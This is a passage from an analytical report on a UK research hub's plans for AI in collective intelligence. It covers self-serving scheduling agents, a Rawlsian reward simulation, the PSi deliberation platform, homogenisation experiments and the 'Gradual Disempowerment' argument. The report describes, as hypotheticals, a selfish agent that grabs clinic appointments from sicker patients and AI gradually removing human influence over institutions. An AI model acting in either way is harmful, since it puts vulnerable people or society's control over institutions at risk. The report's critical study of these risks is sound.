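Tailoring guidance also conflicts with privacy. To tell the two groups apart, the system may need to know about a second illness that patients would rather keep private. Bullock and colleagues give the example of people with diabetes who also have a mental health condition. Each extra detail makes the group smaller and its members easier to identify. The patients with the most to gain from tailored advice may therefore have to give up the most privacy.

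### Agents that serve their own users

Advice tailored perfectly to one person can still harm others who did not request it. Suppose a clinic offers cancelled appointments to whoever claims them first, and one patient has an agent that checks for cancellations every second. That patient is seen sooner, but a sicker patient without an agent waits longer, and the clinic treats no more people than before.

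Bullock and colleagues warn that agents' bias towards their main user can reinforce existing privilege. To address this, Pradeep Murukannaiah, Nirav Ajmeri and Jessica Woodgate have developed an approach in which agents weigh the needs and values of everyone affected. The clinic agent might then leave the appointment for the sicker patient and tell its user why.

That leaves open how an agent should weigh one person's interests against another's. If the agent adds up everyone's gains, small benefits to many people can outweigh a serious loss to a few. The philosopher John Rawls proposed giving priority to the worst-off, a principle known as maximin because it maximises the minimum. In the dosing example, maximin gives 15.

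Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, tested this principle in a simulation that the hub partly funded. Four software agents moved around a grid and could collect berries, eat them or throw them to each other. In one version, tall agents could reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent had its own allotment, and some allotments grew more berries than others.

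The agents learned by trial and error from numerical rewards. Ordinary agents earned 1.0 for finding or eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one to another agent. The Rawlsian agents earned the same for throwing but only 0.8 for finding or eating. They also gained 0.4 for an action that improved the position of the worst-off agent, and lost 0.4 if they passed up a chance to do so. The researchers ran each group 2,000 times, for up to 50 steps a run. They measured well-being by an agent's health and its store of berries. These are the average results for the allotments:

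| Measure | Ordinary agents | Rawlsian agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Berries eaten by the agent that ate least | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of run, in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in berries eaten, though the difference in length was negligible. The Rawlsian agents also made more use of norms of helping, such as throwing a berry when they had high health and a moderate supply of berries and a neighbour was doing badly.

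As expected, agents rewarded for helping the worst-off did so. More interestingly, total well-being also rose, so fairness did not worsen the overall result here, as it did in the dosing example. Total well-being rose less with the tall and short agents, from 35.25 to 37.05.

The published settings seem inconsistent with the reported run lengths. Agents started with 5.0 units of health and lost 0.01 at each step, so even an agent that never ate should have survived 50 steps. A run ended early only when every agent had died, yet the average run was shorter than 50 steps. The comparison between the groups is therefore more informative than the exact figures.

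The simulation also avoids two problems that the hub's systems would face. Every agent could see how well all the others were doing, whereas a real agent would need private information about strangers to know this. Each group also contained only one type of agent, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if some users switched to a selfish agent. In the clinic example, a single selfish agent could take every appointment that the considerate agents left for sicker patients.

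### Who decides what counts as positive

Woodgate and colleagues have a good reason for not just letting agents copy existing behaviour. In a society that exploits some of its members, agents would learn to exploit them too. But someone then has to choose the ethical principle that agents follow, and in this case the researchers chose it. They acknowledge that ethical principles can conflict and that people disagree about them.

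The same choice arises in the hub's definition of collective intelligence, which requires "positive outcomes" but doesn't specify who judges them. The hub addresses this partly through responsible research and innovation. RAI UK, a national programme on responsible AI, describes this as working with stakeholders, anticipating and considering effects, reflecting and responding, and adds that the training and practices for it still need development. Bullock and colleagues say that researchers can agree on the future they want and "work inclusively" towards it. The duties they list mostly concern vetting research partners for security risks, protecting sensitive data and engaging with public debate. In October 2025, for example, AI4CI advertised a free public discussion of AI in cities. These duties may prevent harm, but they don't give the public a vote on a project's aims.

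Organisations have more influence than the public. Bullock and colleagues divide stakeholders into data partners, skills partners and academic partners, with no separate category for the public. They call the data partners, such as the National Health Service, "problem owning" organisations, a term that leaves out the patients who have the illnesses. In *Stakeholder partners*, AI4CI offers partners the chance to "help steer the direction of UK AI research in their sector". The hub's partners include charities, which may speak for patients, but patients whom no organisation represents have no obvious way to influence the research.

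In participatory design, future users help to design a system. The hub plans to work with patients who are hard to reach, along with their carers and clinicians, and groups of people with diabetes have already helped to design AI systems. This can improve a product, but the hub describes participatory design mainly as a way to prototype interfaces, and by that stage someone else may have decided what the system is for. Schneiders and colleagues (2026) started earlier. In their workshops, held outside the hub, participants imagined AI agents and described how these might help or harm the communities they were meant for. A hub project could use a similar exercise before choosing its aims.

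The hub also relies on existing checklists and laws. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* turns the seven requirements into questions for developers and the organisations that use their systems. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) praises it for moving from broad principles to practical questions, such as whether a system has a stop button and whether outsiders can audit it. But organisations assess themselves, and the list doesn't adjust for risk, so it treats a program that assigns aircraft seats the same as one that controls the flight. The list recommends a separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but failing that assessment doesn't lower the ALTAI score.

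Data protection law gives people stronger powers because they can enforce their rights to request their data and object to some uses of it. These rights let a person challenge or leave a system, but they don't let a group of patients change the system's goal.

The hub's measures give the people affected a chance to be heard and some protection from harm, but little power to make decisions. A diabetes project could go further by letting patients choose whether its software should aim mainly for fewer hospital admissions or fewer alarms at night, and giving them the right to halt a trial.

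## Whether AI helps or harms group decisions, and where the hub stands

Researchers disagree about whether AI improves group decisions, such as patients choosing the aim of their own diabetes software. *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) set out both sides early, focusing on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text. Carnegie Mellon University's *New Paper Articulates How Large Language Models Are Changing Collective Intelligence Forever* gives the hopeful example of an online forum where a model turns thousands of contributions into one plan. A short notice of the paper, published under the same title (2024), gives the corresponding fear that groups "might think they're building consensus" when they are only repeating beliefs from the model's training data.

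The same forum could produce either result, and the finished plan might look the same in both cases. Someone would have to compare the plan with what people wrote to tell which result had occurred.

### Memory, attention and reasoning

Riedl and De Cremer (2025) argue in *AI for collective intelligence* that AI can strengthen a group's memory, attention and reasoning. They draw on a psychological account that Gupta and Woolley apply to AI in *Articulating the role of artificial intelligence in collective intelligence*. Collective memory covers what members know and who knows what. Collective attention is how they divide their effort, and collective reasoning is how they settle on goals and choose between options.

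AI can help groups with memory, attention and reasoning. For memory, Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) suggests software that records who made each argument in a meeting and the evidence they gave. For attention, Cui and Yasseri's *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (2024) points to recommender systems that match volunteers with suitable tasks. For reasoning, GESDA's *Collective intelligence* describes DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a model that drafts statements for the whole group from participants' written opinions. Participants rate and criticise the drafts, and the model revises them until the group is satisfied.

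This account helps sort the possible benefits, but it doesn't show that a group will get all three at once. A shared summary might improve a committee's memory but weaken its reasoning, because members who have all read the same summary have less to tell one another.

### How PSi scales a conversation

PSi is an online platform that lets very large groups deliberate, which means weighing reasons together before deciding. It isn't the hub's work. Niccolo Pescetelli and Georgina Denis, who developed it, describe it in a separate part of the 2025 article by Riedl and colleagues that also contains the hub's essay. A PSi discussion runs as follows:

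1. Participants join as they would join a video call, and the platform collects ideas on an open question.
2. The platform puts people into small groups at random and gives each group a few ideas.
3. Each group discusses its ideas and votes on them.
4. The ideas with the most support go into another round of small-group discussions.
5. The rounds continue until every group is discussing the same few ideas and the participants reach a decision.
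6. Language models analyse what people said.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) compares this process to a tournament. Pescetelli and Denis say the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of participants, so the UK's 67 million people could reach a decision in under two hours.

The arithmetic works. Suppose that each of *N* people brings one idea and each group of *g* people keeps one. After *r* rounds, *N*/*g*ʳ ideas remain, so the number of rounds needed is

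*r* = log *N* / log *g*

With groups of ten, 67 million people need 7.8 rounds, or eight in practice. Two hours would allow 15 minutes a round, or 90 seconds for each idea. A hundred times as many people would need only two more rounds.

The drawback of this speed is that nine in ten ideas in this example disappear after only ten people have heard them, so a good idea can fail because it landed in the wrong group. Minority views are especially at risk. If 10% of the population holds a view, its supporters will be a majority in only about one in 6,800 random groups of ten. In the other groups, they have to persuade people who start out disagreeing, which is what deliberation is for, but they have only 90 seconds to do it.

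Pescetelli and Denis also report a PSi discussion of abortion rights among 300 Democrats and 300 Republicans. More polarising ideas received fewer votes. They take this as evidence that PSi resists polarisation, but voting alone could produce the same pattern. An idea that every Democrat supports and every Republican opposes can win only half the votes, while one that 70% of each party supports wins 70%. To show that discussion made the difference, the researchers would need to compare these votes with votes taken before it.

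PSi's London consultation dealt with the minority problem by choosing whom to invite. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) commissioned it, and PSi ran it with the charity Black Thrive. According to Black Thrive and PSi's *Black Voices On Policing* (2023), the consultation sought Black people's views on how communities should scrutinise the police, and engaged 1,390 people between October 2022 and March 2023. One of its recommendations was that MOPAC commission an independent, community-led oversight body.

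The consultation shows that PSi can work outside a laboratory, but a good discussion doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In its response, *Black Voices on Policing* (2025), MOPAC pointed to the Metropolitan Police's race action plan and promised progress updates every six months. The first was due in March 2025, two years after the consultation ended. *Community Scrutiny Must Mean Community Power*, a blog post on MOPAC's later reforms, complains that people have spoken repeatedly and that "systems have listened without changing".

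### How better advice can make a group worse

The main worry about language models is homogenisation, a loss of variety in people's ideas or opinions. It can harm a group even when the model's advice is good.

Suppose that 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. Now suppose they all follow the advice of the same model, which is right 90% of the time. Each voter is much more accurate than before, so no single voter has a reason to stop using the model. But the majority is now right only 90% of the time, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

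A second worry is that relying on AI could weaken a group's understanding. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes between knowing the reasons for a belief and relying on a source that is usually right. Everyone relies on sources, but someone in the community has to understand the reasons. Hila argues that reliable models remove the incentive to do so, and that institutions gradually lose the people who can justify their beliefs. For example, a planning department might keep producing sound flood assessments for years after losing the last employee who could check them. The argument is philosophical, and Hila doesn't measure how fast this loss happens or test whether training could prevent it.

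### Experiments with people and with simulated people

Four studies from 2026 test parts of the argument that AI could harm group decisions. Two used human participants, and the other two used language models to simulate people.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put AI agents into groups with people. Each group had 24 members, who described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In every round they were in random, anonymous pairs, and each member then saw the partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured consensus by the average similarity of the final descriptions, where 1 would mean identical:

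| People / AI agents | Share of agents | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 24 / 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 21 / 3 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 16 / 8 | 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 12 / 12 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 6 / 18 | 75% | 0.73 |

A few agents helped people agree, more agents disrupted agreement, and a large majority of agents restored it but changed the kind of description people agreed on. With three agents, 80% of the final descriptions compared the shape to something real, such as a rabbit. With 18 agents, only 5% did, and the descriptions listed triangles and squares instead. People in that group were also less happy with the final description, so a high consensus score didn't mean that they endorsed it.

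The exact proportions deserve little weight because the reported sample sizes suggest only one group at each main setting, so the dip in the middle may partly reflect who was in those groups. When a weaker model made up a third of the group, consensus rose from 0.53 to 0.73. The task also had no right answer, so the experiment shows that agents can change what a group agrees on, but not that they make its decisions worse.

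Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, also worked with people. They asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some had no AI, some received ideas from it, and some wrote their own metaphors and used AI only to help explain them. The researchers then measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, so higher figures mean less variety:

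| Use of AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI refined the writer's own idea | 0.426 | 0.409 |

If variety is measured as 1 minus these figures, AI ideas reduced it by about 6% among native speakers and 9% among non-native speakers. AI refinement made little difference to the metaphors but made the explanations more alike. Independent evaluators gave higher creativity ratings to people who had used AI ideas. As in the voting example, each person gains from the tool while the group loses variety. The losses were modest, and writing metaphors is very different from making policy decisions, but the result suggests that people should think of their own ideas before consulting a model.

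Replacing the people with language models reduced variety much more. Dong and Yakura had the models write metaphors in the role of each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. The best of the three models produced only 75% of the variety of people working without AI.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, ran a simulation based on records of 100 real discussions in which people tried to solve a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each AI agent one participant's initial answer and let the agents discuss the puzzle. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups when the model was in its ordinary chat mode and 96% when it was in its reasoning mode.

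Their agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed fully, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. This shows that simulated groups are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. It doesn't show that AI makes people agree too readily, because no people took part in the new discussions.

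That finding weakens the study closest to the hub's situation. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 discussions of 50 controversial statements, with language models playing both the people and the AI adviser. Advisers that took a side had more influence when they had a profile of the user. Neutral advisers had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups. Grisold and Schneider present these results as hypotheses, which they remain until someone repeats the study with people.

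### When institutions no longer need people

Even if AI improved every meeting, people could still lose influence over what institutions do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
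2. People influence these systems directly, by voting and buying, and indirectly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a company uses its wealth to shape laws.
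6. Together, these changes could leave humanity permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of states funded largely by oil, which need less tax from their citizens and tend to respond to them less. A government funded largely by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, and the argument concerns a future in which a state might not.

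Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore resistance that would slow it, such as people organising against job losses. Societies notice what is happening to them, and a change this large would probably cause serious conflict well before it was complete.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence public opinion, and governments to use AI to predict and stop protests. Their disagreement with Jedlička is therefore about whether people will act while institutions still depend on them. Laws passed in time might protect people later, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that this only moves the problem to whoever enforces the laws. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that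 people would lose power without conflict, but they could still lose that conflict.

### Guidance and deliberation

Much of this debate is outside the hub's main focus. Most of the studies concern language models and people who exchange opinions, whereas the hub has a broader idea of AI and its plans include little about people arguing with one another.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes a "deliberation-support loop" in which participants propose ideas and give their opinions of them. Software then shows the whole group what its members think, and participants respond with new ideas. The AI4CI Loop, by contrast, mostly collects records of what people do and returns advice. Participants in a deliberation can also reject the question and propose another, which people who receive advice cannot do.

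Each approach suits different decisions. Drivers can't debate every morning who should take which road, so guidance works better there. But if a town is considering closing one of the roads to cars, people have to weigh for themselves whether cleaner air justifies a longer journey for a disabled resident, because they can't determine that from traffic data.

Brookings proposes combining deliberation, which it calls "rooms", with computer models, which it calls "maps". Participants in a deliberation know local conditions but can't see the whole system. Models show the whole system but leave out who will do what. AI could turn a discussion into data for the model and then explain the model's results to the group. In the hub's case, residents could debate what a traffic system should aim for before it guided anyone. Brookings presents the combination as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

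### Which worries reach the hub's systems

Bullock and colleagues, who are researchers at the hub, warn that methods for reaching consensus "can tend to prioritise majority views and experiences". They are "equally interested" in tailored guidance. They also want to protect amateur investors from viral herding, in which people make bad trades by copying one another, as in the 2021 surge in GameStop shares. They list the vulnerabilities of foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) as an open research problem.

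Tailored guidance addresses the majority problem, but only where people can receive different things, as in the earlier dosing example. A town that is getting one new hospital has to choose one site, and the minority still loses that decision even if everyone gets tailored advice.

The strategy doesn't apply the 2026 findings to the hub's systems, so what follows is inference from its plans. Homogenisation is the most direct concern for these systems, because many users would receive guidance from one model. Tailoring the advice to each user wouldn't make its errors independent. Suppose three people's true risks of infection at an event are 2%, 10% and 30%, and a faulty model halves them all. The app would show 1%, 5% and 15%. Each person would see a different number, but all three would be too low for the same reason. A second model built on different data would help to catch such an error,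 but adding more personal detail to the first would not.

Something similar to what Dong and Yakura found could happen in city planning. If many councils asked the same tool for ideas, their plans might become more alike, and a flaw in one might appear in all of them. Councils could reduce this risk by drafting their own plans first and using the tool to test them.

Hila's concern applies to forecasts as well as chatbots, since hospital managers who always follow a bed forecast may lose the ability to judge when it is wrong. Shao's result would matter if the hub used language models to play residents or patients when testing a policy, because the simulated public might agree far more than the real one. It doesn't directly apply to the bed forecast, which doesn't rely on agents reaching agreement.

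By the argument about disempowerment, the hub's approach could both reduce people's influence and give them some. Sensors and phone data could let an agency learn what people need without asking them, so it would have less reason to consult them. But the loop also depends on people following its guidance, so they have some influence if they are free to refuse.

Bullock and colleagues propose "climate avatars", conversational agents that explain environmental data, and suggest that these could also defuse toxic arguments on social media. The avatars would then be taking part in human conversations, as the agents did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. When agents made up half the group or fewer, people were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took to be an AI. This caution disappeared in the group with 18 agents. Labelling the avatars as AI would let people decide how much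 weight to give them, but the hub would also need to limit how many join the same discussion.
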